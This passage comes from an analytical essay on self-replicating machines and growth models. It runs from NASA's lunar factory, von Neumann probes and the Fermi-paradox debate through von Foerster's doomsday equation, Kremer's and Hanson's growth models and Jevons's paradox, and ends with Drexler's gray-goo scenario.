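The team aimed for complete closure in materials, parts and energy, although control could come from Earth. They listed every chemical element the factory would need, changed the design to avoid the exotic ones, and checked that the factory could extract the rest from lunar soil. They included a 7-ton plant for making microchips. The team produced only a design, and NASA's next leadership did not fund the project.

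The mass and the replication time were both assumptions. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team chose 100 tons because NASA could plausibly launch that much and because earlier studies had used similar figures. The team chose one year for similar reasons. Freitas and Merkle also compared the replication times of 126 species and nine machine designs, and fitted a curve in which replication time rises with the fourth root of mass:

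T = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

T is in seconds and M in kilograms. For a 100-ton machine, the curve gives ten years, not one. The curve is a weak guide to factories because it is drawn mostly through living things, but if ten years were right, the thousandfold growth would take a century.

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a similar system for deserts on Earth. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they wanted to turn carbon dioxide into rock to counter global warming, and decided that the machinery would be affordable only if it built itself. Their colony consists of robots 10 to 30 centimeters long, called auxons, which run on electrified tracks. Some scrape up topsoil and others carry it to ovens, which reach 2,300 °C and separate out the ten most common elements. The remaining auxons turn these elements into more auxons, tracks and solar panels.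 The number of auxons would double every three to six months, so a one-hectare colony would cover a square kilometer in roughly 20 to 40 months.

The plan is strongest on energy. Each new panel adds to the supply, since 300 to 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on every square meter during the day. But because the power per square meter is limited, the amount of land limits the colony's size. The case for material closure is much weaker. Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt never said which elements the robots, furnaces and chip plant would contain, so it is impossible to check whether ten elements are enough. The ovens might also leak hydrogen, which could explode.

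### Gathering and building

Lackner and Wendt had a good reason to use only common elements. To collect a rare one, the machines would have to process far more soil, which takes energy and slows growth. Replication time therefore has two parts:

T = m/u + τ

Here m is the amount of a resource that a copy needs, u is the rate at which one machine gathers it, and τ is the time to build the copy once all the resources have been gathered.

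Robert Freitas, who worked on the NASA study, also designed a self-copying interstellar probe in 1980. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives its replication time as 500 years, largely because it accumulates fuel so slowly. Freitas and Merkle list only 53.7 years, but they state the probe's mass without fuel, so their replication time may also leave out the time needed to gather it. If so, gathering fuel takes about 446 years and building the copy takes about 54. Building ten times as fast would then shorten the total only to 451 years, while gathering fuel twice as fast would shorten it to 277.

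In the forest model, an agent gathers u = aR a day. With building time added, the number of copies it makes per day is

1/T = (1/τ) × R/(m/(aτ) + R)

This is the curve Monod found for bacteria. Building time sets the maximum rate, 1/τ, and gathering determines how abundant the resource must be for growth to approach that rate. The forest agents needed two units of wood for a copy and built it instantly. If building took two days instead, an agent in the full forest would need four days per copy, and building twice as fast would cut this to three. With 200 units left, it would need twelve days, and building twice as fast would save only one day.

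The formula assumes that a machine gathers first and builds afterward. If it does both at once, T is closer to the longer of the two times, and faster building reduces T even less when gathering takes most of the time.

Adding equipment may not shorten replication time. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, considers a replicator with two constructors instead of one. It builds twice as fast, but if it is also twice as complex, it has twice as much to build and replication takes just as long. Specialized equipment can shorten replication time if all the pieces are kept in use, because each piece can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose constructor.

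### When copying stops

A machine that is busy copying itself isn't making solar cells. Suppose a job would take one machine W years, and the machines double k times before they all switch to the job. The total time is

kT + W/2^k

The total time is shortest when the number of machines, 2^k, reaches 0.693 × W/T. Hall derives an equivalent rule, which is to switch to production when the replicators' combined size reaches 69 percent of the size of the task. For the NASA solar cells, W is 6,000 years. With a replication time of one year, the best plan is to double twelve times, to 4,096 machines, and finish after 13.5 years. Even if replication takes ten years, the best plan needs only about 102 years.

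This rule gives a reason to stop copying only when the job has an end. Finding primes has no end, so another doubling always leads to more primes in total if enough time is left to use the extra machines, and growth continues until something else limits it.

Wear is one possible limit. Freitas and Merkle note that a real replicator will probably break down or age after a finite number of copies. In the table, every machine makes one copy per cycle and stops after a fixed number of copies.

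| Copies per machine | Machines built after 10 cycles, including the first | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Linear |
| 2 | 232 | 62% |
| 3 | 600 | 84% |
| No limit | 1,024 | 100% |

If each machine makes two copies before it wears out, the population grows exponentially. Three copies each are enough to reach most of the growth rate of machines that never wear out. If the average falls below one, the population dies out. Wear is therefore a serious obstacle only for machines that can barely copy themselves.

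Freitas and Merkle point out that exponential growth needs room to spread and unrestricted disposal of waste and heat, as well as abundant inputs and low losses. If each factory on the ground builds its copies right next to itself, those in the middle soon have neighbors on every side. For triangular, square or hexagonal factories, doubling stops after three to five generations. From then on, only the factories at the edge can copy themselves, and the total grows with the square of time. Starting several colonies far apart delays this but does not prevent it.

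### Growth moves to the frontier

In space, machines can spread in three dimensions. If the outermost ones travel at a constant speed v, then after a time t the population has access to a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)πv³t³

The accessible volume grows as the cube of time, so its relative growth rate is 3/t, which falls as time passes. A population that doubles every year grows at a constant rate of 0.693 a year. The volume grows by a larger percentage than the population until the two rates are equal, after 3/0.693, or about 4.3, years. The population then grows faster and eventually fills the volume. After that, only machines near the frontier find unused material, and their number can grow no faster than the cube of time.

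The speed v determines how much spare room there is after 4.3 years, and so how long exponential growth can continue, but it does not affect the 4.3 years itself. Freitas and Merkle plot probes that multiply by 2.72 every 500 years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light. The growth rates match after 1,500 years, when there are only about 20 probes in a sphere with more than 50,000 stars. At the density of stars near the Sun, the probes would run out of spare stars only after roughly 8,000 years, when there would be nearly nine million probes.

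Calculations that leave out distance can be badly wrong. The website Centauri Dreams describes an estimate by Gregory Matloff in which the number of occupied star systems doubles every 500,000 years and reaches 68.7 billion after 18 million years. Matloff adds that even the slowest method of travel, a slingshot around a giant planet, would not add much to this time. But covering the distance of about 50,000 light-years from the center of the galaxy to its edge in 18 million years takes an average speed of more than 800 kilometers per second, and a slingshot provides less than 100.

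### Tipler's probes

The physicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if other intelligent beings existed in the galaxy, they would have reached Earth by now. Frank Tipler's *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, strengthened the argument with von Neumann's self-replicating machines. A civilization would need to pay for only a few probes, because each would travel to a star, build copies of itself from asteroids and comets, and send them to other stars. Tipler put the cost at about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo program.

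Replication time again has two parts, with travel in place of gathering. For stars a distance d apart, the frontier advances at

d/(d/v + τ)

In Tipler's fast case, the stars are 5 light-years apart, the probes travel at 5 percent of the speed of light, and building takes 100 years. Each step takes 200 years, so the frontier advances 0.025 light-years a year and the probes cross the galaxy in 4 million years. With the rockets of 1980, each trip takes about 17,000 years, so building time hardly matters, and the crossing takes about 300 million years. Even that is short compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years. Since no probes are here, Tipler concluded that nobody else in the galaxy has ever been able to send them.

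The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that a single probe multiplying exponentially would turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies of itself within two million years. They argued that any species intelligent enough to build such probes would recognize the danger and refrain.

Their figure for the galaxy's mass cannot be right, because stars consist almost entirely of hydrogen and helium, and a probe needs metals. They also assumed much faster replication than Tipler did, according to Centauri Dreams. But even at Tipler's building time of 100 years, 66 doublings would turn a planet the size of Earth into 100-ton machines in about 6,600 years, far less than the time spent traveling. Tipler's plan protects the planets by having each probe stop copying once it has made the required number and start exploring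 instead. The dispute is about whether every probe in every generation would follow that instruction.

The argument that every civilization would refrain is weak, because one exception is enough to fill the galaxy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites earlier work that calls such arguments the "monocultural fallacy". Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, offers an explanation that doesn't require civilizations to agree. No component is perfectly accurate, and with finite resources and lifespans, perfect accuracy is never worthwhile. Small errors in one generation cause larger ones in the next, until the probes stop working. Each civilization would then have only a small sphere of probes around it.

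The importance of copying errors depends on the number of generations. Tipler's fast probes need about 20,000 generations to cross the galaxy in steps of 5 light-years, which gives errors many chances to build up. Designers could let each probe test its offspring against the stored description, but the probes must also copy the testing equipment.

### Selection at the frontier

Many generations also leave room for natural selection. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what kind of colonist would end up at the front of a long expansion. He assumed that colonists differ in their goals and that each unoccupied star belongs to whoever arrives first. The time between generations is the sum of the travel time, the time to stop at a star, and the stay there. A longer stay lets a colony launch more "seeds" but delays the advance.

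In Hanson's model, selection pushes colonies at the leading edge to leave each star so early that, on average, only one of their seeds survives. Suppose a seed takes 50 years to cover 5 light-years, only one in a hundred survives the trip, and a colony can build one seed a year. A colony that leaves after 100 years has one surviving offspring on average, and its line advances 5 light-years every 150 years. If it stays for 200 years instead, it has two surviving offspring on average, but its line falls behind because it takes 250 years to advance the same distance.

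Frontier colonists in the model use whatever resources they can collect quickly to travel faster. They would lose their lead if they stayed to collect resources that take a long time to extract, so Hanson expects large regions behind the frontier to have vast unused resources. The result also depends on colonists not coordinating. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behavior at such a frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

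Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the long chain of generations by having a civilization launch probes from one place directly at every galaxy it can reach. On arrival, the probes copy themselves and send the copies to the stars in that galaxy, so only two or three generations separate the founders from almost every colony. This leaves little opportunity for copying errors to accumulate or for selection to favor haste.

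In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, the energy comes from the Sun. Machines take apart Mercury and turn half of it into mirrors and other solar collectors, starting with one square kilometer of panels. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, and turning the material into working collectors takes five years. They calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

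By their figures, the first square kilometer of collectors can supply enough energy in five years to lift the material for roughly 670 more. About six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Gathering material is quick and processing it is slow, the reverse of Freitas's probe. Halving the collectors' power would add only a few years to the project, but doubling the five years of processing would nearly double the project's length.

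Once the collectors are in place, the launch is quick. The table gives the energy and time needed to send probes to every reachable galaxy, for different ways of slowing down on arrival.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass of each probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Total energy, joules | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
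| Fission | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch masses and energies are for probes that carry a 30-gram replicator. Most of a probe's launch mass is fuel for slowing down, except in the last row, where the expansion of the universe slows the probe instead.

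The six hours in the paper's title depend on a replicator mass of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg base this mass on a comparison with living things, noting that a one-gram acorn can build an oak, which makes more acorns. Nobody has a design for a machine of that size that could land on an asteroid and build a civilization's worth of equipment. With Freitas's 500-ton replicator, which they treat as a safe upper limit, the launch takes centuries or millennia. That is still short on a cosmic scale, so their broader conclusion does not depend on the 30-gram replicator.

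Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency more fragile. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram destroys a probe. They estimate that about 31 probes must set out for each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as much dust, the same calculation would give more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy.

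Their plan was also not optimized for speed. Sandberg (2018) acknowledges this in *Space races* and notes that competition within a civilization could lead to different strategies. If two groups race for the same galaxies and each knows the other's plans, the one with more resources can send equally heavy probes to every target and make them faster. In the limiting case, where a group wants its farthest probes to travel at almost the speed of light, it puts about 27 percent of the mass it commits into the probes and burns the other 73 percent to launch them. Having few generations removes the slow selection for speed in Hanson's model, but rivals who plan ahead would still have a reason to devote a lot of resources to speed.

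## 1960–2001: Growth in numbers joined to growth in capability

The self-copying factories and probes that engineers designed make copies no better than themselves, but as people multiplied, they learned to grow more food on the same land and to burn fuels their ancestors had no use for. Between 1960 and 2001, several models combined this growth in ability with population growth.

### The doomsday equation

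In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Population biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as in Verhulst's logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues doubted that this holds for people. Because people communicate, they can combine their efforts against the hazards of nature, so a larger population may keep its members alive more successfully and grow faster per head. The simplest equation with this property is

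dN/dt = kN²

Here the growth rate per head is kN, so it doubles whenever the population doubles. In exponential growth it stays constant.

The consequence is easiest to see by following 1/N instead of N. Under this equation 1/N falls by the same amount, k, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite:

N = N₀/(1 − kN₀t)

That date comes 1/(kN₀) years after the start. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 years, the next three take 15, 7.5 and 3.75, and infinitely many doublings fit into 60 years.

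Super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, does not always reach infinity in a finite time. The philosopher Ord gives the example dN/dt = N ln N, in which the growth rate per head rises only with the logarithm of the population. Such a population eventually exceeds every exponential curve but remains finite at any given time.

Von Foerster's group fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They let the data determine how strongly growth depends on population size, and found that the growth rate per head was proportional to N^1.01, almost exactly as in the equation above. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. It reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. They also calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within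 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The choice of November 13 was a joke, since that was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

### What broke the curve

For three decades, the world's population stayed ahead of the formula's predictions. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, but the actual number was about 5.3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, and after that it failed quickly. It gives more than 60 billion for 2024, but the United Nations (2024) put the population at 8.2 billion. By October 2026 the population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would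 go infinite next month* (2026).

Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Famine and a shortage of land were not the cause. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as von Foerster's paper appeared, and that the global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and to be slightly smaller by 2100. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent probability that the peak will come this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

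*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the date to arrive and thought society would regulate its own numbers. The 1960 paper does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would have to cut the birth rate by about half. Birth rates then fell by about that much, mostly because of decisions families made separately. The limit came from what people wanted, so it offers little reassurance about replicators whose only goal is to make more copies.

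*Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) dates the reversal by plotting the growth rate against population size. Until about 1950 the growth rate rose as the population grew, and since 1962 it has fallen. Extending the falling line to zero growth gives a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. This is again a logistic curve, and it runs above the United Nations forecast. The paper also concludes that the Earth can sustain only about 2.5 billion people, because the growth rate stopped rising at that number. That inference is weak because a change in the growth rate can reflect schooling or contraception as easily as scarcity, and the calculation includes no measurement of what the Earth regenerates.

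### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop that needs no growth in numbers. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord notes that the argument requires each new machine to design its own successor.

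The argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but not to accelerate. If the first machine designs a successor that is 50 percent more capable, and each later percentage gain is half the previous one, improvement never stops, but capability never exceeds 2.4 times its original level. If every machine instead improves on its designer by 10 percent, capability grows exponentially from one machine to the next. Whether capability grows explosively in calendar time also depends on how long each round of design takes, which models of AI research from 2025 and 2026 cover in detail.

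The same possibilities appear in a general equation for capability C:

dC/dt = kC^p

Growth is slower than exponential when p is below 1 and exponential when p equals 1. When p is above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time, and p = 2 gives von Foerster's equation with capability in place of population. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, but such a curve could still describe a long period of growth before some limit takes over.

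Predicting resource use from Good's argument requires a model of how a machine's consumption changes with its ability. A machine that becomes twice as good at design may draw the same power as before, or half as much.

### Impact as a product

Ecologists had a bookkeeping rule for this connection by the early 1970s. In 1971 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren wrote environmental impact as population times impact per person. During a dispute the next year with the biologist Barry Commoner, the second factor was split in two:

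I = P × A × T

P is population, A is affluence (consumption per person), and T is technology (the impact of each unit of consumption). IPAT, as people now call it, is the identity U = N × u, with use per agent written as the work each agent does multiplied by the resource each unit of work requires.

Commoner blamed most of the pollution in the postwar United States on new technology. Ehrlich and Holdren objected that increases that look modest individually can produce a large increase in impact, because the factors multiply. If population rises by 40 percent, consumption per person by 50 percent and impact per unit by 100 percent, total impact rises by 320 percent, compared with the 190 percent obtained by adding the three. Without the population growth, impact would rise by 200 percent, so population accounts for more of the increase than its 40 percent suggests.

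In their 1971 paper, Ehrlich and Holdren went beyond this bookkeeping and argued that population affects impact per person, since a growing population has to turn to poorer ores and drier farmland. This is an empirical claim and could be false. It also runs counter to von Foerster's idea, because in their account additional people make it harder for each person to obtain a living.

The dispute over the factors continues. Bradshaw and colleagues, including Ehrlich, report that population size explains more of the variation in temperature, emissions and ecological footprint since 1962 than consumption per person does. But population and consumption both rose through most of that period, so a closer statistical fit for one of them is poor evidence of how much each contributed.

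### Kremer's inventors

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave von Foerster's equation a causal explanation. He starts from the observation that inventing a tool takes the same resources however many people use it. If every person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all.

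The model has three steps. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α

The exponent α is less than 1, because each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer then makes Malthus's assumption that population rises or falls until income per person reaches a fixed level. This makes population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at two-thirds, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people. Finally, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors, with g as the research productivity of each person:

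(dA/dt)/A = gp

Combining these assumptions gives

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

This is dN/dt = kN², where k = g/(1 − α). Neither half of the loop would produce explosive growth by itself. Population would grow exponentially if technology grew at a constant rate, and would level off, as in Malthus, if technology did not improve.

The result also holds under some weaker assumptions. The economist Charles Jones had argued that the existing stock of technology helps further invention less than Kremer's equation implies. In an extreme version of this argument, every invention adds the same absolute amount to A instead of the same percentage. Kremer shows that the growth rate of population is then proportional to p^(2/3), so population still grows super-exponentially.

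Kremer also explains why the acceleration ended. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so it falls behind as inventions come faster. Income per person then rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. The model therefore predicts that prosperity will slow population growth, even without environmental collapse. Kremer built in the link between high income and low fertility because studies had already found it, so the slowdown is not independent evidence for the model.

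Kremer's main evidence is a series of population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Across the series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and a straight line accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. This falls to 62 percent when Kremer gives longer periods more weight. The earliest population figures come from archaeology and anthropology and could be far off, but growth rates then were certainly tiny.

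A trend over time could have some other cause that also grew stronger, so Kremer looked for populations that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. The model predicts that the largest landmass, which started with the most people, would advance fastest. The last column shows the model's predictions after Kremer chose k to match the Old World.

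| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The level of technology followed the same order as land area. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, while the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and spear-thrower used in mainland Australia. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

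The model matches the ranking better than the numbers. It predicts about a sixth of the Americas' actual density, and it requires a k more than six times as large as the one from the population series. The comparison also covers only four or five regions, and a larger landmass has more species to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The evidence makes it likely that larger populations invented more, but it does not establish that the growth rate was strictly proportional to population.

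### Machines as workers

Kremer's loop passes through human births, and prosperity broke it there. In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what happens when a factory can produce workers. He took a standard growth model and added machines that can replace people:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ, with L = H + U

Output Y depends on general technology A, labor L, ordinary capital K and ordinary computers M. Labor is the sum of human workers H and intelligent machines U. While computers are expensive, nobody builds intelligent machines, so U is zero. Once computer prices fall enough for an intelligent machine to earn back its cost, investors build as many as are profitable.

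In Hanson's example, human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology grows by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output grows by 4.3 percent a year without machine workers, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year with them, doubling every 18 months. With machine workers, labor, previously the slowest-growing input, becomes cheaper and more plentiful as fast as computers do.

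The number of machines grows faster still. Each machine's earnings fall along with computer prices, halving every two years, a continuous rate of 35 percent. For total output to grow at 45 percent a year, the number of machines must grow at about 80 percent, doubling roughly every ten months. Total consumption rises steeply even though each machine consumes less. Hanson calls this outcome Malthusian, although human owners of the machines could become rich.

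The figures depend heavily on what the machines cannot do. If people keep jobs that earn 5 percent of output, perhaps because customers like human waiters, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In a variant where technology improves with experience, shifting only 0.9 percent of output from human labor to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With a shift of 1 percent, growth is no longer steady and its rate rises without limit. Because such a small change turns slow growth into explosive growth, the model is more useful for showing that both are possible than for predicting which will happen.

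Hanson leaves out two constraints that matter in a finite environment. He assumes that machines of all kinds can be built instantly, so replication takes no time, and his equations include no fuel or ore that could run out. The closest they come to a physical limit is diminishing returns to all the inputs together. Hanson cited an extrapolation of past growth that put the shift to doubling times of one or two years at around 2025, but world output has shown no such shift.

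### Four effects of a capability gain

These models use words like "technology" and "productivity" for several different changes. For an agent that lives on a limited resource, a capability gain can have four effects:

- Each agent uses more, because it takes on more work.
- Each copy needs less, either to build or to run.
- Copying gets faster.
- New kinds of resource become usable, as when people learned to burn coal.

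One improvement can have several of these effects at once. For example, if a copy needs less material, gathering that material takes less time, so copying gets faster wherever gathering is the slow step.

How long the prime-searching program's fuel lasts depends much more on how fast it copies itself than on the size of the store or how much each copy uses. A store of 1,000,000 units lasts 161 days when copies double every ten days. Doubling the store adds only ten days, while copying twice as fast cuts the time to 85 days. If each copy burned twice as much from the first day, the fuel would last 151 days, and if each burned half as much, it would last 171.

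In the exhaustion formula, T = ln(1 + gS/C)/g, use per agent changes C, which appears only inside the logarithm, with the stock S. The copying rate g appears there too and also divides the logarithm.

### Five ways to burn a million units

Continuing improvements have larger effects than a single gain. In each of the following cases, there is one copy at the start, and it uses one unit a day. The number of copies doubles every ten days through copying alone, a continuous growth rate of 0.0693 per day. A quantity that doubles every 30 days grows at 0.0231 per day. When the number of copies and the use per copy both change, the growth rate of total use is the sum of their rates, or the difference if use per copy is shrinking.

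| What changes | Growth rate of fuel use, per day | Working | Fuel lasts | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying alone | 0.0693 | ln(69,316)/0.0693 | 161 days | 69,000 |
| Use per agent doubles every 30 days, no copying | 0.0231 | ln(23,106)/0.0231 | 435 days | 1 |
| Both | 0.0924 | ln(92,421)/0.0924 | 124 days | 5,300 |
| Copying rate doubles every 30 days | 0.0693, rising to 0.36 | numerical sum | 72 days | 338,000 |
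| Copying, while use per agent halves every 30 days | 0.0462 | ln(46,211)/0.0462 | 232 days | 9.9 million |

The case with a rising copying rate needs its own calculation, because the exhaustion formula assumes a constant g. If the rate starts at 0.0693 and doubles every 30 days, the number of copies on day t is

N = e^(3(2^(t/30) − 1))

The 3 is the initial rate divided by 0.0231. There are 20 copies on day 30 and about 8,100 on day 60, where steady copying would have produced 8 and 64. The fuel, added up day by day, reaches 1,000,000 units shortly before the end of day 72, when the copies are doubling every 1.9 days. This is the kind of growth Ord describes, faster than any exponential but finite on every date.

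Whatever the rates, growth in both numbers and appetite empties the store sooner than growth in either alone, and thrift without other effects makes it last longer. But copying alone empties the store faster than appetite alone only because of the choice of ten and 30 days. Swapping the two periods would also swap the results of 161 and 435 days.

If use per agent halved every ten days, it would exactly offset the copying, so total use would stay at one unit a day and the fuel would last 2,700 years. If use per agent fell any faster, the program would never use up the fuel.

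Whether the accelerating case uses up the fuel sooner than the case with both kinds of growth also depends on the rates, but it does so over a wide range of them. Even if the copying rate took 145 days to double, the fuel would last only about 124 days, the same as when appetite doubles every 30 days. A limit on how fast the copies can double matters more. If their number could never double in less than five days, the copying rate would stop rising on day 30, and the fuel would last about 94 days.

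Suppose the program still copies itself every ten days but also becomes able to use more kinds of fuel, so that the total it could ever burn doubles every 30 days. The supply then lasts 241 days instead of 161, and by the end the copies have burned about 260 million units. The usable supply would have to grow as fast as consumption to postpone exhaustion indefinitely.

### When thrift increases consumption

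The table's figure of 232 days holds only if the fuel each copy saves goes unused. The English economist William Stanley Jevons thought that savings seldom go unused. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that better engines would deplete Britain's coal reserves faster, rather than protect them as some hoped, because an engine that burns less coal makes steam power cheaper and people find many more uses for it. In Scotland, he reported, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, while the total burned to make iron rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

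The increase in the Scottish case had several causes. The hot-blast furnace, which saved coal, also let ironmasters use a local ore that had been of little value, and the railways would have raised demand for iron anyway. The case shows that total use can rise when efficiency does, but not that efficiency caused the whole increase.

Whether it happens depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. Let ε be the work obtained from one unit of fuel, and suppose fuel is the only cost. If work that is 1 percent cheaper leads people to want η percent more of it, total fuel use is proportional to

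ε^(η − 1)

When efficiency doubles and η is 0.5, fuel use falls by 29 percent. At η = 1 it stays the same, and at η = 1.5 it rises by 41 percent. If fuel makes up only a fifth of the cost, better efficiency lowers the price only slightly, and η would have to exceed about five for fuel use to rise.

Jevons's argument therefore holds for a widely useful input that accounts for much of the cost, as coal did for early steam engines. It fails once people have as much as they want. For example, few households would heat their rooms to 30 °C just because their boiler is efficient. A 2009 review by Steve Sorrell and colleagues found that extra use cancels less than 30 percent of the expected savings in household heating and driving in rich countries. The argument also fails if a tax keeps the cost up or if another input is scarce.

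For the prime-searching program, more primes are always better, so its demand for fuel has no upper limit. The effect of using less fuel per copy depends on whether the saved fuel can produce additional copies. If the copies run the same machines and installation takes as long as before, the fuel lasts 232 days. If the saved fuel runs just enough additional copies to keep total fuel use on its old path, the number of copies doubles every 7.5 days and the fuel lasts 161 days, the same as with no improvement. If gathering fuel is what takes the time, halving the fuel needed also halves the time per copy. The population's growth rate then doubles every 30 days while fuel use per copy halves, and the fuel runs out after about 76 days. The same improvement can therefore cut the life of the fuel supply by more than half or extend it by ten weeks, depending on what had limited the copying.

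### When the drivers add and when they reinforce each other

When the number of copies and the resources each one uses both grow exponentially, the growth rate of total use is the sum of the two rates. Neither rate affects the other, so total use also grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. The resources run out sooner than they would with only one kind of growth.

The drivers reinforce each other when the level of one determines the growth rate of the other. In Kremer's model, a larger population produces inventions faster, and those inventions allow the population to grow. Hanson's learning variant has the same structure once machines do enough of the work. The loop needs both connections. Copies that only search for primes make no improvements, however many there are, and improving the arithmetic they use to find primes does not speed up copying.

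Even a weak loop changes the result considerably. Suppose some of the copies look for faster ways to install the program, and every doubling of their number makes copying 7 percent faster. The equation is then

dN/dt = 0.0693 × N^1.1

The fuel lasts about 102 days instead of 161, and by the end the copies double every three days. Without a limit on fuel, the equation would give an infinite number of copies on day 144.

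With the full strength of von Foerster's equation, dN/dt = 0.0693 × N², the number of copies becomes infinite on day 14.4. Shortly before then, it would reach a million and be doubling about once a second, but the copies would have burned only 200 units of fuel in total. No program installs itself on a million machines in a second, so the shortest possible replication time would stop this growth long before the fuel ran low.

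## 1986–2004: Nanoscale replicators that consume the biosphere

How quickly a machine could copy itself became a serious question in 1986, when the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The book proposed "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that would build things atom by atom, including more assemblers. Each of Drexler's replicators follows a tape of instructions and gives its copy an identical tape, so they are the simplest case of machines that copy themselves and pursue a fixed objective without improving themselves.

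### Ten hours in a bottle

Drexler's replicator, in a description that Freitas and Merkle reprint, has several robot arms, a tape reader, and a simple computer. Drexler estimates that it contains fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumes a billion to leave a margin for error. Assembling a million atoms a second, it would build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to replicate under good conditions.

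Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion replicators

If the original replicator alone could make copies, it would have made 36. At a billion carbon atoms each, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, the 69 billion replicators would together weigh little more than a milligram. After another eight hours they would weigh a ton, and 38 hours after the start they would outweigh the Earth.

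The example assumes unlimited supplies. The replicators float in a bottle of chemicals that provides both building material and energy, so their replication time doesn't include time spent gathering either. A bottle can hold enough chemicals to make a milligram of replicators, but not a ton. To keep multiplying, they would have to find material and energy outside the bottle. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might do this, spreading like pollen and destroying the biosphere within days. The scenario became known as "gray goo".

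### Food, sulfur and wind

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast nanoscale replicators could consume the biosphere. "Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of an environment.

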